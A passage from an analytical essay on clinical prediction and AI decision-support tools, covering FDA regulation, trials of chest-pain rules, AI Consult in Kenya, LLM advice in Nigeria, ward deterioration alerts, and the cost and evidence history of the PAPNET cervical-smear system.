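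Several other conditions narrow the exemption. Software that analyses a medical image or an ECG waveform is always a device. So is software for urgent decisions, because the doctor has no time to review anything. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. The *National Law Review* points out that many situations in health care could count as time-critical.

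Baxt's network might have met the condition about inputs, since doctors entered their own findings. But it was meant for emergency decisions about heart attacks, so it would probably count as a medical device today. Hedén's network, which read the ECG recording directly, certainly would count as one.

The law therefore allows opaque software, but software can avoid FDA regulation only if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its advice. A plain-language description would not necessarily have exposed the asthma rule. It would have disclosed that the data came only from hospital patients, and an attentive reader might have worked out the rule from that.

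Who is responsible has become a more pressing question with generative AI, which includes large language models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers were lobbying the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. If they are right, few doctors can be learned intermediaries for such software, no matter how much of its reasoning it shows.

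### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

The FDA's rule assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some cases the clinicians also saw a model's predictions, with or without a heat map. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

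On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. This is how the models changed their accuracy:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did serious damage, and the heat maps prevented little of it. The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 could easily be due to chance. But heat maps are poor explanations, and a sentence such as "pneumonia likely because the patient is over 80" might have alerted more people to the bias.

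Clearer explanations do not always help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested a system that justified its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use themselves. Clinicians were more confident and more trusting with the explanations than with the same AI alone, but not significantly more accurate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed people the complete formula of a simple model that predicted apartment prices. Seeing the formula made people better at working out what the model would predict but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were members of the public, and doctors might do better on a subject they know.

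These experiments are evidence against the idea that a busy doctor will catch errors by reading explanations one patient at a time. They are much less relevant to what happened in Pittsburgh, where specialists examined a whole model before anyone used it and had time to ask why asthma looked protective. I think that kind of inspection is well worth requiring for any model that predicts the results of treatment.

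We don't know how reliably specialists can find errors by inspecting a model. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule but overlooked lung disease and chest pain, and we know about the asthma rule because somebody noticed it. Researchers could measure reliability by planting known errors in several models and giving panels of specialists either an additive model or a network with tools for examining it. They should count both the planted errors the specialists find and the correct terms they delete, since an expert who removes everything surprising would also remove any real discovery.

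## Do better predictions change what happens to patients?

A model can be accurate, work well in other hospitals and pass inspection by specialists without helping patients. A patient benefits only if a doctor sees the prediction, believes it and changes the treatment because of it, and if the new treatment works better than the old one would have. Wyatt and Altman put effectiveness last among their four requirements, and researchers have tested it least. Most of the trials from the 1990s to 2026 found small or no detectable effects on patients, although a few on hospital wards found large ones.

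### How much of a prediction reaches the patient

*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, gives some idea of how much of the software's advice clinicians miss or reject. In the six studies that reported usage, clinicians used the software in 45% to 89% of eligible cases. In four studies, they overrode 12% to 38% of its alerts. Multiplying the lowest rates of use and acceptance (0.45 × 0.62) and then the highest (0.89 × 0.88) suggests that clinicians see and accept between 28% and 78% of the advice. Much of the advice they accept will match what they already planned to do.

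Suppose a hospital uses a model on 1,000 patients with a dangerous condition. The rates below are invented, but those for seeing and believing the prediction fall within the ranges in the review.

| Step | Share | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects the condition | 90% | 900 |
| The doctor sees the prediction | 70% | 630 |
| The doctor would otherwise have missed the condition | 20% | 126 |
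| The doctor believes the prediction | 75% | 95 |
| The doctor changes the treatment | 80% | 76 |
| The change prevents serious harm | 10% | 8 |

The model is right about 900 patients and saves eight of them from serious harm. A perfect model would save less than one more, while getting every doctor to look at the predictions would save about three more. If the condition is a heart attack and 7% of patients with chest pain are having one, the hospital must run the model on about 1,900 patients with chest pain for one to benefit.

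The result depends heavily on how often doctors miss the condition without help. The earlier calculation for a chest-pain trial assumed that doctors send home only 4% of patients with infarctions. If the third row is 4% instead of 20%, the number of patients who benefit falls from eight to between one and two.

Multiplying the rates is accurate only if each one applies equally to all the patients left at that step. More patients will benefit than the table shows if doctors mostly consult the model when they are unsure, and fewer will if doctors mostly reject it when it contradicts them. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of randomised trials of prescribing software, found that clinicians followed the advice between 17% and 74% of the time. If doctors in the example believed and acted on only 17% of the predictions that contradicted them, about two of the 1,000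 patients would benefit.

### Chest-pain rules in the 1990s

Emergency doctors had computer-derived estimates of risk before Baxt trained a network on chest pain. The best known came from Lee Goldman and colleagues, who built a decision tree by recursive partitioning. In this method, a program finds the yes-or-no question that best separates patients with infarctions from the rest, then repeats the search within each resulting group. The Goldman rule used nine clinical findings and two features of the ECG. Its 1982 version is the American tree that Tsien and colleagues tested in Edinburgh and Sheffield.

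Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested the effect of giving doctors at an urban teaching hospital the rule's risk estimates, along with advice on where to send patients. The trial ran in six 14-week cycles. In each cycle, doctors received the estimates and advice for five weeks and worked without them for another five, with two-week gaps so that habits from one period could fade before the next. The estimates arrived on flowsheets and stickers, and nobody discussed them with the doctors.

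The estimates made almost no difference. Doctors admitted 52% of patients when they had the estimates and 51% when they didn't, and sent 10% to the coronary care unit in both cases. The average stay was 4.9 days either way. Even low-risk patients, whom doctors could most safely have sent home, received the same care with or without the estimates.

The trial had 1,921 patients, enough to rule out a large effect, such as a fall in admissions of 10 percentage points. If about half of the patients came in each kind of period, the 95% interval for the change in admissions runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 5.5.

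Many doctors may never have looked at the estimates. When a university hospital attached a chest-pain rule to the back of its emergency department forms, doctors reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients, and it changed one decision. Those who ignored it mostly said they trusted their own judgement or had no time. More senior doctors used it less.

Doctors can also learn from a rule and then stop needing it. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial at a 100-bed rural hospital, where trainee doctors received cards with probability charts in alternate weeks. The cards had no effect on how often they used the coronary care unit. But its use had already fallen steeply after a talk explaining the charts, at least six months before the trial. The odds ratio was 0.165, equivalent to a fall from 60% of patients to 20%, for example. The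 study was small, and something else may have changed around the time of the talk. If the talk was responsible, comparing weeks with and without the cards could not show the charts' benefit, because the doctors already knew what was on them.

The most successful chest-pain tool of the decade printed its answer where doctors were already looking. ACI-TIPI was a regression model that estimated the probability of acute cardiac ischemia and printed it on the patient's ECG. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a controlled trial with 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments. Some of the main results were:

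| Patients | To coronary care, without → with the score | Sent home, without → with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No ischemia, seen by unsupervised trainees | 14% → 10% | 45% → 56% |
| No ischemia, in hospitals with large coronary care units | 15% → 12% | 49% → 52% |
| Stable angina, in hospitals with large coronary care units | 26% → 13% | 20% → 22% |

Doctors using the ACI-TIPI score still admitted 96% of patients with heart attacks or unstable angina to a coronary care or heart-monitoring bed, so the score did not make them less careful with these patients. Roughly 6 million Americans arrive at hospitals with such symptoms each year, and the ACI-TIPI researchers estimated that wide use of the score could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary stays, or about one for every 30 visits.

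These gains all come from subgroups, and if a trial examines enough subgroups, some will show differences by chance. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance (P = 0.09). But it makes sense that the score helped unsupervised trainees most, since their decisions left more room for improvement. Patients who avoid a needless night in coronary care benefit directly, even though the trial found no change for those having a heart attack.

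Neither tool was a neural network. *The use of artificial neural networks in decision support in cancer* (Lisboa and Taktak, 2006) found 396 studies of networks in cancer, of which only 27 were clinical trials. Twenty-one of the trials reported a benefit and six did not. But a study could count a more accurate diagnosis as a benefit, so a reported benefit did not necessarily mean longer or healthier lives. A study labeled a trial was not necessarily prospective either, since all 61 of the "clinical trials" in the earlier Medline search had used retrospective data.

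Prospective trials are still rare. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three devices on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### AI Consult in Kenya

One of the largest efforts to fill this gap took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see the patients. In 2024 Penda gave the officers a tool that commented on their notes when they clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that they used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations.

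Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, so that it ran without a click. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the record system sends the notes to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal with an explanation. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

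*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The AI group had one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies error rates of about 29% with the AI and 35% without it. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

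The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the local county, and described the project as a quality improvement study. Its main weakness is that the physicians judged written records, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a cluster-randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned clinicians, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient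 was in decided which cases counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08).

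The two results can point in opposite directions because patients in each clinic were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts treatment failures from 4% to 3% in one clinic and from 2% to 1.5% in a second clinic with healthier patients. If 1,000 of the 1,400 AI patients attend the first clinic and 1,000 of the 1,400 comparison patients attend the second, each group will have 36 failures. The combined totals would then show no benefit, even though the tool prevented a quarter of failures in both clinics.

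The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, although it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The estimates favored AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes the clinics more likely to agree.

The trial was also too small to detect an effect of this size. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They multiplied the required number of patients by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With the same multiplier, the formula used earlier for chest pain shows what it would take to detect a 23% reduction, from 2% to 1.54%:

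n = 1.5 × 7.84 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0154 × 0.9846] / 0.0046² ≈ 19,300 per group

That is about 39,000 patients in total, four times as many as the trial had. If AI Consult prevents 23% of failures, a trial the size of this one would fail to detect the effect about 70% of the time. So the trial does not show that the tool has no effect. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

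A useful tool could easily have produced this result. Suppose AI Consult prevents a diagnostic error in 5.5% of visits, as Korom and colleagues found, and one such error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, well inside the trial's interval. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, made a similar point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes.

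### What the clinicians did with the advice

In the Kenyan trial, physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Notes written with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into the notes, so these ratings don't show how much of the advice reached the patient.

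The evidence on treatment is less encouraging. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and to 79% when they did not. The trial also found no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure, malaria or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, however, and the odds ratio for correct antibiotic use could have been anywhere from 0.48 to 1.55. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by 15 cents per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents per patient.

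Physicians also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Although the tool now displayed its advice automatically, clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewing physicians thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Clinicians may also have been right to ignore some of the advice, because a physician reading the notes knows only what the clinician wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed to avoid this problem. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A large language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic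 independently examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

The health workers liked the advice and used it to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

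Laboratory tests supported the physicians at the clinics. The model led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect a significantly larger share of the patients who had these conditions.

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the advice that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap with the physician's plans.

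This result casts doubt on the ratings of notes in both Kenyan studies. It does not show that AI Consult gave bad advice, since that was a different tool with different users. The Nigerian health workers were also seeing patients beyond their usual range, and said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. The physicians' own plans may sometimes have been wrong, and because of a software error, their ratings were properly blinded for only 491 patients. Nobody received treatment based on the model's advice, so the study cannot show whether that advice would have affected patients' health.

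### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that doctors in a large emergency department stopped asking for advice from SHAKED, a system built on several language models, even though its advice seemed good. This was an early-stage evaluation, meant mainly to check that the system was safe and usable.

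*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) covers 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the AI tool SHAKED. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

The odds that a doctor would open the system also fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 19% seven hours later. Yesil blames fatigue, but the same pattern could appear if the department got busier as the day went on. Doctors were more willing to use SHAKED when they needed a radiology consultation, so they may have been saving it for cases where it seemed worth the time.

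The four-week study was long enough to show that doctors lost interest, but it had little chance of showing a benefit to patients. Length of stay depends partly on waits for free beds and laboratory results, which advice to doctors can't shorten. And if doctors use a tool about half the time on average, even one that works well loses about half its effect.

### Alerts on hospital wards

Some hospitals send alerts to a rapid response team, which goes to the bedside when a patient seems to be getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health did this in 11 New Jersey hospitals with the Epic Deterioration Index, the commercial score that predicted deterioration less well than the simple NEWS score in the Connecticut comparison. The index updates every 15 minutes from data already in the record and alerts the team when a patient reaches the highest risk category.

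Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the system, deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 18% lower. That is equivalent to a fall from 23.1% to 19.8%, so differences between the patients account for about a quarter of the raw fall.

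This was a before-and-after comparison, which is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Anything else that improved care over the same period would also have lowered the death rate. The definition of "high-risk" could also be a problem, because if staff began to measure vital signs more often, the index might have picked up more patients with brief, harmless changes. Adding 242 patients who all survive to a group of 1,000 in which 231 die would reduce the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6%. Risk adjustment should remove some of this effect, but only if the recorded data reflect how ill the patients were.

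The hospitals had also trained staff and changed how they responded to deteriorating patients. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the senior researchers, said that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That may explain how a mediocre score was part of a successful programme, so another hospital cannot expect the same result just by switching on the score.

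*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a stronger design to study the same index in four units of one hospital. It compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients are nearly equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. The main outcome included both emergencies, such as transfer to intensive care, and calls to the rapid response team. In New Jersey, by contrast, the system was supposed to save lives by prompting more calls. Counting calls as bad outcomes could therefore make a programme look worse even when it is working as intended.

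The best evidence that a prediction tool can save lives comes from CONCERN, a machine-learning system that looks for signs in nurses' records that they are worried about a patient, such as how often they check on them. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a summary from the university department that developed the system, reports a 35.6% lower risk of death. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings.

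If the two groups in the CONCERN trial were of similar size, they had about 450 deaths in total, compared with six in the Kenyan trial. The CONCERN trial would still be worth repeating in other hospitals, since it covered only two health systems and a fall in deaths of more than a third is surprisingly large for a warning system.

### Useless tools or small trials?

The disappointing trials may mean that the tools do not help patients, or that the trials were too short and too small to show that they do. How doctors responded to the advice can help distinguish these explanations. If a tool does not change what doctors do, a larger trial will not show a benefit. But if doctors' decisions change and patients' outcomes stay about the same, the trial may have had too few events to show a benefit.

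Lee's trial fits the first reading, because doctors treated patients the same way with and without the estimates. A larger trial would only have made the absence of an effect more certain. But this result applies to estimates on stickers, and ACI-TIPI did better by printing a similar estimate on the ECG. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of newer tools, reports the same contrast between passive alerts and software built into clinical work. One of the built-in tools, for pneumonia, was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days.

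The Kenyan trial fits the second reading better, though the case is not strong. The main estimate favors AI Consult, and the interval includes a worthwhile benefit. But the clearest improvements were in the notes, which the Nigerian study suggests are a poor guide to the care a patient receives. Newer models probably give better advice than the May 2025 release of GPT-4o that the tool used. However, the trial's reviewers already approved of 92% of the red alerts they examined, and better advice will not help much if clinicians fully follow only a fifth of it.

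CONCERN shows that such tools can help. It also suggests looking for a benefit among hospital patients who are getting worse, because their risk of death is high and a team can often do something about it. Software has little room to improve outcomes for primary care patients with colds, who nearly always recover whatever it recommends.

### A trial that could decide

The simplest way to improve a trial of AI Consult would be to enroll patients at higher risk, such as young infants and adults with several chronic diseases. If 8% of them had a treatment failure without the tool, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 9,100 patients instead of 39,000, which is fewer than Penda enrolled in its completed trial. The result would apply only to such patients, but they have the most to gain.

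Researchers should randomly assign clinicians within each clinic, so that care with and without the AI is equally common there and the result doesn't depend on statistical adjustment. A third group of clinicians should use a fixed checklist without any AI. If this group did as well as the AI group, the benefit would come from more careful record-keeping, as some of it probably did in Leeds. Adding the group would require 50% more patients, and detecting a small difference between the AI and the checklist would require even more.

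As in Nigeria, a physician should also re-examine a random sample of patients on the same day, without seeing the first clinician's notes. This would show whether the tool improves diagnoses or only the way clinicians write them down. The researchers should record how often clinicians see the advice, how often it differs from their first plan and how often they follow it, so that if the trial finds no benefit, they will know which step failed.

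Counting only hospital admissions and deaths would avoid arguments about what a treatment failure is. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial using only these outcomes would need more than 100,000 primary care patients. Trials of that size are possible in hospitals, which already record the outcomes. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists one that began in February 2026 and plans to include 150,000 patients at eight sites. The trial gives clinicians new risk scores, including one for deterioration. Its main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises, which is only an early step towards helping the patient.

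The same trial could answer the harder question of whether the scores reduce deaths if its researchers also compared deaths between the groups. If half of the patients were randomly assigned to care with the scores, and 0.95% of the others died, as in the CONCERN trial, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate to 0.78%. This estimate uses the Kenyan multiplier of 1.5 to account for similarities among patients.

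## Approval, payment and the market: cervical smears and mammograms

Hospitals and laboratories rarely wait for trials of that size before they buy software. Two neural-network products of the 1990s reached the market based on their makers' own studies. PAPNET searched cervical smears for abnormal cells, and the ImageChecker marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The FDA approved each as a second check on a human reader. PAPNET's maker went bankrupt within four years, while software like the ImageChecker became routine in American breast screening.

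### How PAPNET searched a smear

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells from the cervix spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to read cells, searches it under a microscope for changes that can lead to cancer. The search is hard because a slide can hold 300,000 to 500,000 normal cells and as few as half a dozen abnormal ones, according to Edgar's *Casting A Net*, a profile of PAPNET's inventor, Mark Rutenberg. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) puts the share of smears that look normal although the woman has a serious lesion at 10% to 20%. Sometimes this happens because the technologist overlooked the abnormal cells, and sometimes because the cells never reached the slide, in which case rereading it cannot find them.

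Rutenberg was a biomedical engineer in the defence industry, where neural networks helped to tell missiles from decoys. He founded Neuromedical Systems in 1988 to apply the same idea to cells. Farnsworth and colleagues describe how the finished system worked:

1. The laboratory read the slide by hand and sent it to a scanning centre. Australian laboratories sent theirs to Hong Kong.
2. An automated microscope with a video camera recorded the slide, and a first program selected images for closer analysis.
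3. A neural network ranked those images and kept the 128 most suspicious.
4. The centre returned the images on tape or disk, and a technologist looked through them on a monitor.
5. If any cell looked abnormal, the technologist went back to the original slide and, if necessary, read all of it again.

The network produced 128 images even for a healthy woman, without making a diagnosis, and a person decided whether any of them mattered. The technologist could see the cells in these images, so nobody had to trust the network's hidden reasoning about them. But a cancer cell that the network ranked 129th would not appear on the screen.

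### Approval and a $400 million company

In 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, Neuromedical said PAPNET had never missed a smear with cancerous cells in the company's own tests, although academic studies were still years away. The company expected to charge $5 a smear.

An FDA advisory panel unanimously backed PAPNET in August 1995. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reports that the system had detected 517 of 534 abnormal smears, or 97%, in a test of 1,247. This sensitivity was given without a specificity, and 43% of the test smears were abnormal, compared with about 6% in Farnsworth's Sydney laboratory. A gynaecologist at the meeting said PAPNET could increase the detection of suspicious smears by up to 30%. Rutenberg used this as a sales claim, telling Edgar that a laboratory finding 100 abnormal smears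 a day would find 130.

The FDA approved PAPNET on 8 November 1995, but only for a narrow use. *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) limits it to smears already reported as negative, in addition to the rechecks that laboratories already had to do. A laboratory that bought PAPNET would therefore still have to read every smear by hand and do its usual quality control, and would pay for PAPNET as well.

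Investors still backed Neuromedical Systems, the maker of PAPNET. The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1* gives a launch price of $18 a slide for laboratories and an estimated $35 for patients, and puts the expected proceeds of the company's share offering at $75.1 million. The offering was the most successful by a diagnostics company that year, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*, which puts the company's valuation at $400 million. That was 160 times its 1995 revenue of $2.5 million. In October 1996 the FDA let the company advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed smears as manual re-examination of the same number of slides, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*.

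### What rechecking found

The pathologist Leopold Koss had begun testing PAPNET in 1990. In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* (1997), Koss, Sherman and colleagues re-examined 487 smears that ten laboratories had reported as negative. The smears came from 228 women later found to have invasive cancer or a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer. With PAPNET, they found missed abnormalities in 72 of the women (32%), or 44 (19%) if the debatable category of "atypical cells of undetermined significance" is left out.

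This shows that laboratories were missing abnormalities that mattered, but not how often PAPNET would find one in ordinary work, because every woman in the group was already known to have serious disease. The 9,666 comparison smears are more useful for that. PAPNET found definite lesions in 127 of them, or 1.3%. Koss and colleagues calculated that this was 5.1 times the yield of the laboratories' usual quality-control rechecks, but they took the laboratories' figures from past records rather than having people recheck the same slides.

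Farnsworth and colleagues in Sydney, who had no ties to the company, ran every negative smear from nine months of routine work through PAPNET. Of 54,658 smears, 266 turned out to be abnormal, including 17 with high-grade lesions. This raised the laboratory's count of abnormal smears by 7%, while the company had claimed up to 30%. Biopsies eventually confirmed 22 high-grade lesions that the first reading had missed. The team also tested PAPNET on 1,022 smears already known to be abnormal. It caught all 124 with high-grade lesions or cancer, but led reviewers to call 112 of those with milder abnormalities normal.

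Farnsworth thought the gain was worthwhile. But the study compared PAPNET with no recheck, and a second person looking at the 54,658 slides would also have found some of the 266.

O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998), in *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, came closer to answering that question. They used 5,478 smears from US Air Force clinics, all already rechecked by hand. After viewing PAPNET's images, technologists re-examined 1,614 of the smears under the microscope. Further review changed the category of six, or one for every 269 re-examined, all to some type of "atypical cells". One of the six women later proved to have a low-grade lesion.

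Yields differed widely among the three studies. The last column is the number of slides multiplied by the launch price of $18, and it excludes the technologists' time.

| | Smears rechecked per extra abnormal smear | PAPNET fees per extra abnormal smear |
|---|---|---|
| Koss and colleagues, comparison smears | 76 | $1,370 |
| Farnsworth and colleagues | 205 | $3,700 |
| O'Leary and colleagues | 913 | $16,400 |

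The studies used somewhat different definitions of abnormal, but the order of their results makes sense, because the more thoroughly people had already searched the slides, the less was left for PAPNET to find.

### The price of one more abnormal smear

O'Leary's study became famous for its cost estimate. JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a news summary of the study, put the cost of finding each extra abnormal smear at $33,781 with PAPNET and $1,065 by hand. The journal's editor concluded that a prudent health system would not use the device widely.

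That comparison made PAPNET look worse than the study did. O'Leary and colleagues gave a range of $5,825 to $33,781 per abnormal smear found, or $6.40 to $37 a slide, and the summary used only the top figure. At the bottom of the range, PAPNET cost five or six times as much per abnormal smear as manual rechecking, rather than 32 times. PAPNET was also at a disadvantage because people had rechecked the slides first and found the easier cases. According to Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned*, manual rechecking cost about $3 a slide. If so, it had found one abnormal smear in 355, compared with PAPNET's one in 913. The 32-fold gap is therefore roughly a 12-fold difference in price multiplied by a 2.6-fold difference in yield. A fairer order might have removed the difference in yield, but it would not have changed the price per slide.

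In France, Jouveshomme, Baffert and colleagues (1998) reached a similar verdict in *Computer assisted analysis system for cervico-vaginal smears*. They judged PAPNET no better than manual re-examination at detecting precancerous lesions and six times as expensive, and advised the public hospitals of Paris not to buy it for rechecking smears.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim of 7.1 times as many missed smears. A likely reason is that manual re-examination varies a great deal. A tired technologist rechecking slides that a colleague has passed will find very little, so almost any other method looks good in comparison. A specialist who knows that the recheck is part of a study will find more. The FDA's figure may have been right for some laboratories but not others.

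Finding missed cases is a real benefit, but a buyer has to weigh it against other uses of the money. Three things made PAPNET's detection of missed cases less valuable than it sounds.

Cervical lesions usually take years to become cancer, and women have repeated smears. If each smear misses 30% of lesions and the misses are independent, three smears in a row will miss only 2.7%. Misses are not always independent, and Koss's 228 women had an average of two earlier negative smears. Still, the next smear will catch many of the lesions that PAPNET would have caught now. Many mild lesions also clear up without treatment.

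Rechecking slides also cannot help women who have not had a recent smear. O'Leary told Relias Media that 80% of cervical cancer cases are in women who have not had one for five years. On that figure, even a perfect recheck of every slide in the country could prevent at most a fifth of cases. If it cost $100 to persuade a woman who has stopped attending to have a smear, and to take and read it, the $33,781 would pay for smears for about 338 such women.

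Neuromedical replied that military women were younger and healthier than average. O'Leary did not accept this, and it is doubtful, since the women were aged 12 to 88. Brian Levitt, a gynaecologist in Georgia who used PAPNET, objected that O'Leary's laboratory had unusually good readers. This objection is fairer, and the table above supports it. A careless laboratory would have benefited much more from PAPNET, though it could also have started by paying a second person $3 a slide to reread them.

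Levitt thought patients should decide, offered each a consent form and said that most were willing to pay the $49. Patients paying for themselves made up nearly the whole market, because most insurers would not pay.

### A better use, and what replaced it

PAPNET made more sense as a replacement for the first reading. Farnsworth's technologists read an average of 42 slides a day by hand and 126 with PAPNET. Britain's National Health Service paid for a trial of this use, reported by Bosanquet (1999), in *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears*. Laboratories read 21,700 smears both ways, and independent experts reviewed a selection:

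| | PAPNET | Conventional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 83% |
| Specificity | 77% | 42% |
| Time per smear | 3.9 minutes | 10.4 minutes |

The specificities come mostly from smears that had looked suspicious to somebody, because the experts reviewed 2,906 abnormal smears and only 298 negative ones. They do not mean that ordinary reading raised a false alarm for 58% of healthy women. Even in its best trial, PAPNET needed to be much cheaper. At the American launch price of $18, the saving of 6.5 minutes would cover the price only where an hour of laboratory time cost at least $166. At the $5 that the company had planned in 1990, the figure would have been $46.

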